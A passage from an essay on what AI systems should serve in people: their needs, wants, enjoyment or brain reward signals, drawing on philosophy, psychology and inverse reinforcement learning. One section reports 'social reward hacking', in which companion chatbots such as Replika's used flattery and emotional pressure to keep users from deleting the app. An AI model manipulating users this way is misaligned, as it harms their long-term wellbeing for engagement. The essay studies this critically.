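The test doesn't work when two terms apply to the same things but name different properties. Max, a theatre impresario, needs more singers but not more dancers, and everyone who sings happens to dance too. "Singer" and "dancer" apply to the same people here, but being a singer and being a dancer are different properties, and Max needs people with the first. The problem doesn't arise for water and H2O, because they are the same substance.

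An assistant that knew some chemistry but nothing about the thirsty man's beliefs could work out that he needs H2O. It would have to know how he thinks to predict what he will ask for, or whether he will accept a glass labelled "H2O". Identifying someone's welfare needs therefore requires less knowledge of her mind than identifying her wants, but more knowledge of her body and circumstances. Goal needs are different, because they depend on what she is trying to do.

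### How necessary is necessary?

Wiggins tries to say exactly what it is to require something. In Colton's reconstruction, leaving out the details about time, the idea is this:

A person needs something if and only if there is at least one realistically possible future in which they escape harm, and they have that thing in every such future.

Colton shows that this excludes too much. If you wake up in the desert at sunset, wearing shorts and a T-shirt, as the temperature starts to fall, you need a campfire. You also need warm clothes, and you could use a dune buggy to drive to safety. But any one of these would save you, so you could survive without any particular one. By Wiggins's definition, you need none of them in particular, only something that will keep you warm or take you away. The definition also implies that you need to skip a painful appointment with a good dentist tomorrow, because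 you will be unharmed tomorrow only if you skip it. And it leaves out precautions such as helmets, which cyclists need even though many people who don't wear one never get hurt.

Colton proposes to compare two futures instead. A person needs X if her life would be worse without X than with it, in a way tied to a minimum level of life quality. Meeting the need must bring her life, at least for a while, closer to that level than it would otherwise be. The comparison includes benefits and burdens at other times, so it handles the dentist example. A second version handles the helmet example by using the expected quality of her life. Colton's approach also suits a developer better, because nobody can survey every possible future, but a developer can run a trial that compares people who have a certain kind of help with people who don't.

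The developer would still have to set the minimum level. Some philosophers put it at survival. David Miller puts it at a minimally decent life in the society a person belongs to, and Elizabeth Anscombe put it at flourishing. Colton thinks ordinary speech supports setting it at a life that is going well, since we aren't glad to hear that a friend's life is "minimally decent". The student needs food and sleep but not an education if the level is survival, and she may need a private tutor if it is flourishing.

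This is one reason people complain that "need" is elastic. Another is that what people say they need changes over time. Many people saw refrigerators, central heating and internet access as luxuries when they were new, and many now see them as needs. Sceptics suspect that a need is only a desire that society has come to expect people to satisfy.

### Few needs, many satisfiers

Several theorists have tried to answer this complaint by listing needs that do not change. In *A Theory of Human Need* (1991), Len Doyal and Ian Gough identify two basic needs that a person must meet to take part in any form of life without serious impairment. These are physical health and autonomy, by which they mean the mental ability to weigh up options and decide between them. Below these they place intermediate needs, such as clean water, protective housing, security in childhood, significant relationships and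 appropriate education, for which social scientists can find measures. For example, a policymaker can check whether a town has clean water, and epidemiologists can check whether it improves health.

The Chilean economist Manfred Max-Neef gives a longer list of nine needs in *Human Scale Development* (1991): subsistence, protection, affection, understanding, participation, idleness, creation, identity and freedom. He holds that these needs are the same in every culture and period, but that their satisfiers vary. Satisfiers are the things, practices and institutions through which people meet their needs. For example, food can meet the need for subsistence, and a school can meet the need for understanding.

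Max-Neef also classifies satisfiers by their effects on other needs, which someone looking at one need at a time would miss. Breastfeeding meets a baby's need for subsistence and also contributes to protection and affection. An overprotective family meets a child's need for protection but inhibits freedom, identity and several other needs. Commercial television, in his view, meets the need for idleness at the expense of understanding and creation. The essay-writing assistant could be similar, because it gives the student her Sunday evening back but leaves her understanding less.

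Distinguishing needs from satisfiers, the things that meet them, is the main reply to both the worry about elasticity and the charge that lists of needs covertly reflect one culture's values. The Stanford entry on needs gives the example of a Bedouin who says he needs camels and a good copy of the Koran, and a young New Yorker who says she needs internet access and reliable public transport. On this reply, they share needs such as mobility and participation in their communities, and only the satisfiers differ. Likewise, internet access became necessary for meeting existing basic needs because people now find jobs and handle official business online.

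The reply works well where the link between satisfier and need is causal. Inuit and people in malarial regions need different precautions to stay healthy, and doctors from anywhere could agree on which. It works less well when people disagree about what would count as meeting the need. *A Theory of Human Need*, Soper's review of Doyal and Gough's book, points out that the more abstract a list of needs is, the less it offends relativists and the less it helps with policy. Relativists can accept that everyone needs to avoid serious harm, but they object when someone claims to know what avoiding it consists of, or prescribes the satisfiers that would guarantee it.

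For example, two teachers could agree that the student needs an "appropriate education" but disagree about whether she can get one while an assistant writes her essays. They could settle the factual part of their disagreement by testing what she has learned. But if one thinks education is for learning to write and the other thinks it is for learning to direct machines that write, no test of her learning will settle that difference.

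David Braybrooke's theory has the same difficulty with needs themselves. He derives his list from what people require to be a citizen, parent, householder and worker. A monk who has chosen to be none of these might reasonably ask why these roles should determine what counts as a need. Braybrooke requires only that people have a genuine choice to take on the roles, which partly answers the monk's objection.

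As for elasticity, the distinction explains how the things people need can multiply while their basic needs stay the same, but it doesn't stop them from multiplying. If schools began to set homework on the assumption that every pupil had an AI assistant, a pupil without one would be at a disadvantage and would need one. Miller accepts this sort of change. He calls literacy a societal need, since a person can't live a decent life without it in a technologically advanced society, and he thinks such needs are objective even though they vary. That seems a fair description, but it means a company can create a genuine need for its product by changing what everyone else expects.

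### Maslow's ordering

Abraham Maslow's *A Theory of Human Motivation* (1943) sets out the best-known psychological theory of need. Maslow ordered needs from physiological needs through safety, love and esteem to self-actualisation, the realisation of one's potential. A need tends to dominate someone's behaviour until she has largely met it, and then the next one takes over, though Maslow allowed for exceptions. His needs are partly motives, whereas Doyal and Gough's don't depend on motivation. For example, a person has to avoid infection to stay healthy whether or not she is driven to.

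Louis Tay and Ed Diener tested some of Maslow's ideas in *Needs and Subjective Well-Being Around the World* (2011), using Gallup World Poll data on 60,865 people in 123 countries. According to the University of Illinois, where Diener worked, the poll ran from 2005 to 2010 and asked about money, food, shelter, safety, social support, respect, self-direction and mastery, as well as positive and negative emotions. In cultures all over the world, people who reported that more of their needs were fulfilled were happier.

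The study gave less support to the ordering of needs. Diener told the University of Illinois News Bureau that people can report good relationships and self-actualisation even when their basic and safety needs are not completely fulfilled. Meeting basic needs had the strongest link with how people rated their lives overall, while social support and respect had the strongest link with positive feelings. The study therefore offers little support for an AI system that waits until someone is well fed and safe before paying attention to her friendships.

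All of this evidence is correlational. The poll didn't follow the same people over time, and cheerful people may report more support and respect than gloomy people in the same circumstances. The study also measured whether people's needs were met, not which needs drove their behaviour, so it tests Maslow's theory of motivation less well than it tests the idea that people whose needs are met tend to be happier.

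### Autonomy, competence and relatedness

The psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed self-determination theory, which has a shorter list of needs and much more research behind it. *Blood donation and subjective wellbeing* (2026) describes the theory's three basic psychological needs. Autonomy is a sense of acting freely and by one's own choice, competence is a sense of being able to do things well, and relatedness is a sense of closeness to the people who matter in one's life. The study measured each need by having people rate three statements, such as "I have a say in what happens" and "I feel loved and cared about", from 1 (not at all true) to 7 (very much true).

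The theory predicts that people do better when these needs are satisfied, even if they don't care much about them. This makes it a theory of needs rather than wants. Chen and colleagues (2015) tested the prediction by surveying 1,051 young adults in Belgium, China, Peru and the United States. Satisfaction of each need was associated with greater wellbeing, and the strength of the link did not depend on how much a person wanted the need satisfied. *A Validation Study of the Work Need Satisfaction Scale* notes that it did not depend on culture either.

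*Clarifying Eudaimonia and Psychological Functioning to Complement Evaluative and Experiential Well-Being* lists several studies that surveyed the same people three times. This lets researchers check whether some feature of a person or her surroundings predicts later need satisfaction, and whether that in turn predicts how she fares later still. Need satisfaction accounted for the whole link between a supportive teaching style and pupils' engagement in high school, and between materialism and both life satisfaction and depression. It also accounted for the link between self-critical perfectionism and symptoms of binge eating. Repeated surveys are better than a single one because they show what came first. But the researchers didn't change need satisfaction themselves, so something else, such as improving health, could have raised both need satisfaction and wellbeing.

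The measures are also a problem. "I feel loved and cared about" is almost a report of wellbeing itself, so we would expect people who agree with it to be happier on average. And if people who have adapted to deprivation underreport their illnesses, as Sen suggests of the widows near Calcutta, they may also overstate how much say they have in what happens.

Autonomy is the need that critics most often call Western. *The Contribution of Basic Psychological Need Satisfaction to Psychological Well-Being*, which compares older adults in China and France, describes their argument that satisfying autonomy should matter more to the wellbeing of Westerners, and satisfying relatedness should matter more in collectivist cultures. The results from Chen and colleagues count against this, at least for young adults. The article on China and France also reports that Church and colleagues found lower average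 satisfaction scores in Japan, China, Malaysia and the Philippines than in non-Asian countries such as the United States and Mexico. But a lower score doesn't show that the need matters less to people, only that they feel less satisfied or answer more modestly.

Defenders of the theory also distinguish autonomy from independence. A woman who follows her parents' advice is acting autonomously if she does so because she agrees with it, but not if she does so only because she fears them. This is another case of the distinction between needs and satisfiers, which works better here than it did for education because researchers can ask people whether they endorse what they do. The three needs may not be as separate as the theory implies, though. In the validation study's questionnaire data from Korean workers, competence and autonomy were so highly correlated that they were hard to tell apart.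 The study's conclusion that needs are universal goes well beyond what a Korean version of one questionnaire can show.

### Needs as a target for AI

An AI system could serve needs simply by obeying rules that protect people. Rieder, Hutler and Mathews propose something close to this in *Artificial Intelligence in Service of Human Needs* (2020). They think it is a mistake to plan for machines with human-level autonomy, because current and near-future systems are "semi-autonomous", meaning that they can choose and act only within limits. They compare these systems with animals, children and people with diminished capacities, and conclude that developers should give the systems principles and restrictions that protect human interests. They consider this permissible only as long as nobody aims to build machines with human-level autonomy. Such a system would not have to work out what each user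 needs, but somebody else would have to decide which human interests the restrictions protect, and a person's interests could include getting what she wants as well as what she needs.

Human and Watkins (2022), in *Needs and artificial intelligence*, call for "needs-aware" AI, which would use measurements of people's needs to make decisions. Its designers would judge it by how well it met those needs. In their example, a person who needs better nutrition might satisfy that need with cauliflower, carrots or rice, depending on where she is and what she can get. Because one satisfier can serve several needs and one need can have several satisfiers, they think AI could help match needs with satisfiers. They also want researchers to study needs that arise from living and working with AI.

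They acknowledge that researchers have no agreed definition of need and don't know which needs should have priority or how best to measure whether someone's needs are met. They do not propose answers, so their article is more a research agenda than a specification. But their nutrition example identifies the need with the gap between what the person requires and what she has, a choice that would affect how a system behaved. Philosophers usually distinguish a currently unmet need from a standing need, such as the need for sleep, which a well-rested person still has. A system that tracked only gaps would detect no need for company in someone with good friends, and so would have no reason to avoid disrupting those friendships until she began to lack company.

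A standard based on needs looks most useful in long relationships between people and AI systems, because a companion or personalised assistant can change both what a person wants and how she judges the help she gets. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025), in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, point out that developers usually treat a person's wants as fixed before she meets the system. Socioaffective alignment means aligning a system with human goals while accounting for how the person and the system influence each other.

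Kirk and colleagues worry about "social reward hacking", in which a system uses social cues to get longer conversations or higher ratings at the expense of the user's long-term psychological wellbeing. Examples include flattery and emotional pressure not to leave, as when chatbots on the companion app Replika tried to talk users out of deleting the app. Kirk and colleagues describe three dilemmas and use the three needs of self-determination theory to explain why each matters.

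Conflicts between a person's present and future selves involve the need for competence. An assistant that gives instant results may satisfy this need only shallowly, because competence also includes the ability to change one's behaviour and surroundings. Kirk and colleagues suggest that a system could build in some friction to keep people's abilities from declining. The student's assistant might ask for her outline before it drafts anything. Kirk and colleagues ask how to weigh long-term wellbeing against present wellbeing but don't give a figure or a rule, so a developer would have to decide how much friction to impose on a student who objects to it.

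A system that influences the preferences it serves can threaten its users' autonomy. Kirk and colleagues want people's choices to remain authentically their own, even though people take advice more readily from those they feel close to. They would let a system offer evidence and sound arguments for changing a preference if the user is looking to change it, but they concede that legitimate changes are hard to tell from undue influence. If a developer counted every change as undue influence, the system could not teach anyone anything.

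For relatedness, the dilemma is how to balance the company of AI against the company of people. A companion chatbot may relieve loneliness, an effect researchers have since measured in trials. But someone who gets used to a companion that always agrees may lose practice at compromise, and lonely people tend to become more attached to chatbots, which could leave them lonelier still. Kirk and colleagues don't say how much human company a person needs, or whether a chatbot can satisfy the need for relatedness at all. Researchers can't settle this with the usual questionnaires, because a woman who talked only to a chatbot might sincerely rate "I feel loved and cared about" a 7. Whether her need is met depends on whether people need to feel loved or need someone who loves them. Hedonists and objective list theorists are divided by the same disagreement.

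## How do wanting, enjoying and needing come apart in people?

People usually want what they enjoy, and often need it as well. A hungry person wants dinner, enjoys it and benefits from it. But psychologists and neuroscientists have found cases in which people want things they don't enjoy, or keep doing things they no longer have a reason to do. A model of a person's motivation would have to distinguish these cases, which a single ranking of their preferences would not do.

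### Wanting without liking

In the 1980s the dominant theory was that dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, produced the pleasure of food, sex and drugs. Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, describe the experiments that changed their minds. To detect enjoyment without making an animal work for a reward, they used facial expressions. Rats, like human babies, lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones.

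The researchers used a toxin to remove 98–99% of the dopamine from parts of the rats' brains involved in reward. The rats stopped eating, drinking or pursuing any other reward. But when the researchers put a sweet solution in the rats' mouths, the rats licked their lips as much as healthy rats do. They could even learn to dislike a sweet taste. In other experiments, the researchers stimulated the dopamine system, and the rats pursued and ate more food but showed no sign of enjoying it more.

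Robinson and Berridge concluded that dopamine produces "wanting" (technically, incentive salience), a pull towards a reward that is often set off by something associated with it, such as the sight of a lighter. They use quotation marks to distinguish it from ordinary wanting, which has a goal the person could state, such as giving up smoking. A smoker can want to quit and "want" a cigarette at the same time.

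An experiment with an electrified rod shows how far "wanting" can depart from liking. Rats normally avoid the rod after one or two shocks. When researchers stimulated the amygdala, a brain region, each time a rat encountered the rod, the rat kept coming back to touch it and climbed over a barrier to reach it, even though the shocks were still unpleasant. When researchers paired the same stimulation with either sugar or cocaine, the rats pursued that one and ignored the other. A system that inferred the rats' welfare from their choices would wrongly conclude that the rod was good for them.

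In people, Parkinson's disease depletes dopamine. Patients give normal ratings to sugar and milkshakes, even when they are too apathetic to seek them out. Some Parkinson's drugs stimulate dopamine receptors directly, and up to 45% of patients who take them may develop strong new urges, which can lead to compulsive gambling, shopping or binge eating. Others crave far more than their prescribed dose of L-Dopa, a medicine that raises dopamine levels, although they don't like it more than other patients do. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* adds that L-Dopa doesn't increase ordinary people's ratings of pleasure.

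Wanting and liking may be less separate for some pleasures, such as music, than for milkshakes. *Ventral tegmental area dopaminergic action in music therapy for post-traumatic stress disorder* describes an experiment by Ferreri and colleagues in which L-Dopa and a dopamine-blocking drug had opposite effects on people's responses to music. The review presents this as evidence that dopamine helps cause musical pleasure.

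Robinson and Berridge use the distinction between wanting and liking to explain addiction. They propose that repeated drug use makes the dopamine systems of vulnerable people react more strongly to drug cues, and that the change lasts for years. Liking does not have to fall as this happens. In a study that followed drinkers for ten years, those who developed alcohol use disorder wanted alcohol more over time but liked it about as much as before.

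People may not know what they "want". In one experiment, cocaine users could press one button for saline or another for a dose of cocaine too small to feel. They insisted that both buttons gave a placebo and that they had pressed them equally often, but they had pressed the cocaine button more. An assistant would have needed to see their choices to detect the motive, and to hear their reports to learn that they felt no effect from the drug.

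This mechanism doesn't explain every repeated choice. Robinson and Berridge use it to explain compulsive addiction, and they note that only 25–40% of people who try heroin become addicted. "Wanting" also depends heavily on circumstances. Flight attendants who smoke typically don't crave a cigarette on a long flight until near the end, when they will soon be able to have one. A model of what a person wants would therefore have to include their situation as well as what they like.

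### Habits and goals

People can also act without "wanting" anything. Robinson and Berridge retell a story from the psychologist Edwin Guthrie, who was explaining to a visitor that eating an apple was an excellent way to avoid smoking. The visitor pointed out that Guthrie was smoking. He was so used to lighting a cigarette after eating that he had done it without noticing.

Psychologists call an action goal-directed if it depends on what the person expects to get from it and how much she currently values that. A habit is a response that a familiar situation triggers, regardless of how much she currently values the result. Habits save effort and are often useful. *Demonstrating and disrupting well-learned habits* gives the example of looking both ways before crossing a street, which ought to persist even when there is no traffic.

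The standard way to tell goal-directed actions from habits is to change the value of the result. Researchers train a rat to press a lever for food, then make the food unappealing, for example by pairing it with poison. Then they let the rat press the lever again without giving it any food. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* describes a finding by Adams that moderately trained rats press less after this change, while rats with much more training keep pressing. With the extra training, pressing the lever had changed from a goal-directed action into a habit.

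It has been hard to show this in people. Tricomi and colleagues trained volunteers to press keys for two kinds of snack, then had them eat one kind until they were sick of it. People with one day of training then pressed less for that snack, but people with three days kept pressing. Three other groups failed to reproduce the result, and *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reports five failed attempts to create habits in the laboratory.

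Many volunteers in the later experiments kept pressing for the unwanted snack, even after only one day of training. Two of the research groups thought the task created habits very quickly. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected that these people still had a goal, perhaps saving the food for later or doing well in the experiment. To test this, the researchers replaced the snacks with money and made one of the outcomes a loss. Most of the 107 students adjusted to the new values, and the amount of training made no difference. Those who did not adjust were more likely to have misunderstood the instructions.

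This shows how easily an observer can mistake an unknown goal for a habit, though people do have habits, which other researchers have detected by making volunteers respond very quickly. Suppose the student learns that next week's essay won't count towards her grade, but on Sunday she pastes in the question anyway. She may be doing it out of habit, or she may not want her teacher to think she has stopped trying. A reminder that the essay doesn't count might be enough to stop her if it's a habit, but it wouldn't address a worry about her teacher's opinion.

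An addiction can involve goals, habits and "wanting" together. Robinson and Berridge point out that people addicted to drugs have to find money, locate a supplier and negotiate a purchase, often in new and difficult circumstances, which nobody could do by habit alone. They think an intense "wanting" drives this planning. So the fact that someone pursues a goal flexibly and intelligently isn't evidence that she will enjoy reaching it, or that she endorses it.

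### Predicting how things will feel

A person who distrusts her cravings can still ask which option she expects to enjoy. Research on affective forecasting, or predicting one's own feelings, tests how accurate these expectations are. *Do We Know What We Enjoy?* notes that people can usually tell whether an experience will be pleasant or unpleasant. But the psychologists Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson found that people overestimate how strongly and how long events will affect them. This error, known as the impact bias, appears in predictions about breakups, academic tenure and elections.

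One reason people overestimate how much an event will affect their happiness is that they focus on the event and forget what else will be going on. College football fans overestimated the effect of a win or a loss, partly because they expected to think about the game more than they did. Their error was smaller when researchers first had them consider what else would be on their minds.

People's errors in predicting their feelings are often moderate. In *Be optimistic or be cautious?*, 42 people predicted how positive they would feel if someone accepted their offer. Their predictions averaged 7.05, but their ratings when it happened averaged 6.35. The effect size was 0.64, and psychologists conventionally call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The other effects in the paper's two experiments, including those for bad outcomes, ranged from 0.34 to 0.47.

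Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012) argue in *Accuracy and Artifact* that the usual method exaggerates how much people overestimate an event's effect on their happiness. Researchers ask people to imagine, say, that their candidate has won an election, and to predict how happy they will feel in general. Many people take this to mean how they will feel when they think about the election. Afterward, the researchers ask how happy they are in general, without mentioning the election. In studies of the 2008 US presidential election and of exam grades, people accurately predicted how they would feel about the result. They overestimated only its effect on their feelings in general, and a clearer question reduced that error.

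Wilson and Gilbert replied in *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013) that Levine and colleagues had left out contrary studies and misclassified others. For studies that asked people about a specific event immediately after it, Levine and colleagues calculated an average effect of −0.01, meaning no bias, while Wilson and Gilbert calculated 0.50.

*Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive* (Levine, Lench and colleagues, 2013) reports a new experiment in which one group read a summary of a newspaper article about a child's death and predicted how bad they would feel after reading all of it. Their average was 4.92 on a nine-point scale. Other people read the whole article. Those who rated their feelings at once averaged 4.33, a difference from the predictions small enough to be due to chance. Those who first answered a few questions about the writing averaged 3.41, and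 those who first watched a neutral two-minute video averaged 2.93. The effect sizes for the differences between these three groups and the predictions were 0.29, 0.74 and 1.06. People seem to be fairly good at predicting how something will feel while they attend to it, but bad at predicting how soon they will attend to something else. This matters most for purchases and decisions that people live with for years and rarely think about.

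People predict their feelings on ordinary days more accurately. In *Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life* (Moeck, Grewal and colleagues, 2026), 209 adults predicted each evening how they would feel the next day, then were asked nine times during that day how they felt. On a 100-point scale, they overestimated their positive feelings by about 3 points and their negative feelings by about 6. They also had some idea of which days would be better or worse than usual. Predictions for a whole week were less accurate, and people overestimated their negative feelings by 16 points. Moeck and colleagues conclude that people are reasonably accurate in everyday life. That seems true of the next-day predictions, but the weekly errors seem too large to fit that description.

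Dopamine may also affect people's predictions of what they will enjoy. In *Dopamine Enhances Expectation of Pleasure in Humans*, Sharot, Shiner and colleagues (2009) gave people L-Dopa while they imagined pleasant future events, and they later expected more pleasure from those events. So asking someone what she expects to enjoy may not be a fully independent check on what she "wants".

### What people would choose, and what would make them happier

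Examples like addiction and shock rods can make us overestimate how often people knowingly choose the option they expect to make them less happy. To measure this, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012), in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, surveyed 1,066 patients in a Denver doctor's waiting room, 1,000 adults representative of the United States and 633 Cornell students. They described pairs of options and asked people which they would choose and which would make them happier or more satisfied with life. In one pair, the first job paid $80,000 and left time for 7.5 hours of sleep, while the second paid $140,000 but left time for only 6.

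People gave the same answer to both questions 83% of the time. The table shows some of the results, leaving out students who expected no difference in happiness.

| First option or second option | Same answer to both questions | Happier with first, would choose second | Happier with second, would choose first |
|---|---|---|---|
| More sleep or more income (national sample) | 92% | 7% | 1% |
| More sleep or more income (students) | 75% | 23% | 1% |
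| Highly selective college or more social one (students) | 75% | 3% | 22% |
| Following a passion or a practical career (students) | 62% | 35% | 3% |
| Apple or orange (students) | 95% | 3% | 2% |

In all seven scenarios where one option offered more money, people favoured that option more when choosing than when predicting their happiness. Students' choices also tended to differ more from their predictions in scenarios based on important decisions in their lives than in the choice of fruit.

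Benjamin and colleagues had the students compare the options on eleven other aspects of life to see what else people cared about. Predicted happiness alone accounted for 38% of the variation in their choices, the other eleven aspects for 21%, and all twelve for 41%. After the researchers controlled for happiness, the aspects that contributed most were a sense of purpose, control over one's life, family happiness and social status.

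Only 7% of the students said that any such disagreements in their answers were mistakes, though 23% thought they would regret them. Many said they had been thinking of their families or long-term goals. If hedonism is false, an assistant that steered these students towards the happier option could make their lives worse. But people don't always endorse their choices either. When Benjamin and colleagues asked some of the students which option they would *want* themselves to choose, in 28% of cases the answer differed from the choice they had predicted.

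The remaining 17%, where people would choose the option they expected to make them less happy, may be an overestimate, because asking the same person what they would choose and what would make them happier may prompt them to look for a difference. When separate groups answered the two questions, the average difference between the share who would choose an option and the share who thought it would make them happier fell from 10.8 to 7.4 percentage points.

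The figure may also be too low. Some people in Denver chose between an easier life and a career that would make them famous after their death, with three different incomes attached to the easier life. At any one income, about 12% chose the option they expected to make them less happy, but 22% did so for at least one of the three. The choices were also hypothetical, so nobody had to resist a snack or a phone within reach. And the survey compares choices with the happiness people expect, not the happiness they get. Someone who chooses a better-paid job because she wrongly thinks it will make her happier is counted as choosing the happier option.

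The survey supports trusting people's choices in most small matters, at least as a guide to what they expect will make them happy. It gives less support for trusting their choices about careers or about money versus other things, and a few such choices can affect a life more than thousands of choices between an apple and an orange.

### What feelings can tell an adviser

An assistant could also ask people how they feel, which would reveal things their choices do not. For example, it could learn that an apathetic Parkinson's patient would enjoy a milkshake if someone brought him one. If the student says she feels ashamed every time she hands in an essay, that is some evidence that she wants more from the course than a certificate.

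But a feeling can be a sign of an unmet need without showing which one. Levine and colleagues note in their 2012 paper that emotions are usually about something, but people sometimes feel irritable or anxious without being able to identify the cause. A man who is irritable every evening may be short of sleep, food or company, or he may have too little say in his work, which is a lack of autonomy in self-determination theory. He may blame his job when the cause is that he goes to bed at two in the morning. His irritability fits all of these explanations, just as the student's pasting fitted both of hers.

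The assistant could suggest an earlier bedtime for a week and see whether his mood improves. The result would be better evidence than his first guess, but not conclusive, because relieving a feeling doesn't always meet the need behind it. A few drinks might cheer him up as much as seeing friends would, but he would still lack company. Some unmet needs also produce no feeling at all. High blood pressure, for example, can go unnoticed for years.

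Even sincere reports of feelings depend on when people are asked. In the study by Moeck and colleagues, people rated their negative feelings at an average of 24 out of 100 during the day, 29 when looking back on the day and 32 when looking back on the week. A developer who wanted to reduce unhappiness would have to decide whether to count the feelings people report at the time or those they remember later.

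### Aligning AI with the brain's reward signals

Choices, predictions and reports can all mislead, so one might look for something more basic that shapes them. In *AI Alignment and Human Reward*, Butlin (2021) considers whether AI systems should learn people's reward functions and promote the things to which those functions assign positive value. Some researchers think the brain learns by reinforcement, much as an artificial agent does. If so, a person's reward function is her innate disposition to treat some things as good and others as bad when learning. Food, sex and some kinds of social interaction probably have positive values, and injury and illness negative ones. A person has to learn to value ice cream, books and particular friends.

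This target is appealing because the rest of a person's values depend on it. She learns those values from the rewards she gets in her circumstances, so she would have learned different ones in different circumstances. Using this target could help when people have adapted their preferences to hardship. For example, a labourer may have learned to expect nothing better than exhausting work, but her body still treats injury as bad.

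Butlin tests any such target by asking whether a life that scored highly on it would be good for the person living it. He compares a high-reward life with the goods on objective lists. Such a life would include plenty of food and little physical suffering. It would also include good relationships, if people can get high levels of social reward only from real friends and family. The goods most likely to be missing are knowledge, achievement and the development of one's abilities. But psychologists have found that people are motivated to learn, explore and play for their own sake, and some researchers explain this by proposing that progress in learning is itself rewarding. If so, a high-reward life would involve learning a good deal. The student might work out her own argument about the French Revolution, although the theory doesn't guarantee that she would find this more rewarding than a free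 evening.

Butlin then raises three doubts, the first about where reward comes from. An artificial agent usually receives its reward from outside, but an animal's brain has to generate its own reward signals from what it perceives. If the signal is what matters, someone could have a high-reward life by having her brain stimulated. The rats that sought out the shock rod suggest how badly this could go, since brain stimulation made them pursue something that hurt them.

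His second doubt is about pleasure. If pleasure is the reward, then any very pleasant life is a high-reward life, including one in Nozick's experience machine. This doesn't follow if pleasure is only a signal of reward, or one kind of reward among others. Robinson and Berridge's work makes the question harder to settle because it separates enjoying a reward from being motivated to pursue it. A developer would need to know which of these, if either, the reward function describes.

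The values people learn may also differ from what their reward function values. *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that reward strengthens the thoughts and actions that led to it, such as the thought that it would be fun to see one's friends. A person who learns this way may come to care about those friends, and not about reward. If her reward function values only social interaction in general, a system that promoted only such interaction would have no reason to preserve any particular friendship, as long as it could find her equally rewarding company elsewhere. She would probably object, and most objective list theorists would agree with her.

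Butlin's third doubt is whether people have reward functions at all. Reinforcement learning may be a poor model of how people learn values and make choices. Even if it is a good model, a person may have more than one reward function, since most researchers think the brain uses several systems to learn what to value. A cigarette after dinner might count as a success for the system behind a person's habits but as a failure for the system behind her plans. A developer would then need some standard other than reward to decide which system to serve.

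## Can what people want be inferred from what they do and say?

An AI system meant to give people what they want has to find out what that is, usually from what they do and say. Inverse reinforcement learning, the problem of inferring someone's reward function from their behaviour, is a precise version of this task, so researchers have proved some results about how far it can succeed. These results mainly concern systems that serve preferences, but they also matter for systems that serve wellbeing, because what people want is part of the evidence about what is good for them.

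### Videos or sleep

Suppose Nadia stays up watching videos instead of going to sleep on 80% of evenings. Researchers usually assume that people are noisily rational (or Boltzmann-rational), which means that they choose better options more often but not always. The probability of each option is proportional to the exponential of its reward:

P(videos) = exp(*r*_videos) / (exp(*r*_videos) + exp(*r*_sleep)).

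Nadia's odds of choosing videos are 80 to 20, or 4 to 1, so the difference between the two rewards is ln 4, or about 1.39. An assistant using this model would conclude that she prefers videos, and might have another ready when she finishes the first.

But videos are available at once, while the benefits of sleep come the next day. Suppose this immediacy adds 2 units to the pull of videos without making Nadia value them any more. The difference in value is then 1.39 − 2 = −0.61, so the same choices imply that she prefers sleep. Without the extra pull, she would choose videos on only about 35% of evenings. An assistant that used this model might offer to dim her screen at eleven.

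Watching her for another thousand evenings would measure the 80% more precisely but wouldn't show which model is right, because both predict it. Assuming that her choices are noisier doesn't help either. Researchers often multiply the rewards in the formula by a number β, which is lower for noisier choices. The inferred advantage of videos is then ln 4 divided by β, which is positive for any positive β, so only a bias toward videos can reverse the conclusion that she prefers them.

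*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) criticises standard RLHF for keeping the rationality parameter β fixed, as if human error were uniform noise. It proposes varying β with the context so that a system gives less weight to choices likely to be affected by bias. An assistant could then rely less on what Nadia does at midnight and more on what she chooses at breakfast for the coming night.

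Suppose that at breakfast she chooses videos only 35% of the time, as the immediacy model predicts. Perhaps, instead, she forgets in the morning how much she enjoys videos, which lowers their appeal by 2 units, and her evening choices show what she really wants. Both explanations predict every choice she makes, morning and evening, and differ only in which choices are mistakes.

### A planner and a reward function

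Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this problem is general. They describe a person as a reward function *R*, which represents what she wants, and a planner *p*, which turns her reward function into behaviour and includes all her biases. Her policy π, which is what she would do in every situation, is the result of combining them:

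*p*(*R*) = π.

They make the task as easy as possible by assuming that the AI system already knows her whole policy and how the world works. It can predict everything she will do, so watching her would teach it nothing more. It only has to work out which planner and which reward function produced the policy.

Their theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof takes one line, because one possible planner produces the policy whatever reward function it receives. So even knowing everything Nadia would do doesn't rule out any hypothesis about what she wants. Similarly, if you know only that two numbers add up to 10, the first could be anything until you learn something about the second.

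Economists and computer scientists already knew of a milder problem that arises even for rational people. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that choices reveal only differences in long-run value:

log(π(*a*|*s*) / π(*a*′|*s*)) = *Q*(*s*,*a*) − *Q*(*s*,*a*′),

where *Q*(*s*,*a*) is the value of taking action *a* in situation *s*, including everything that follows. If Nadia is noisily rational, her 1.39 is a difference of this kind. It combines tonight's fun with tomorrow's tiredness, as she expects it to be, and doesn't show how much each contributes. To separate what people want from what they believe, researchers have to add assumptions. For example, they might assume that a player serving in a game wants only to win it, and then infer the player's beliefs.

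*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) shows that even an expert's behaviour determines her reward function only up to a "state-dependent potential". Roughly, adding a bonus for entering a situation and taking it back when she leaves wouldn't change her best course of action. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that observing a rational agent in enough different environments can resolve this sort of ambiguity. It can't necessarily resolve the ambiguity they identify, which arises because the person may not be rational.

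The ambiguity can also be costly. Regret is how much value a person loses because a system acts as it does instead of in the way that is best for her. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a result by Everitt and colleagues, that for any policy π the system follows,

max over *R* of Reg(π, *R*) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and *R* of Reg(π′, *R*).

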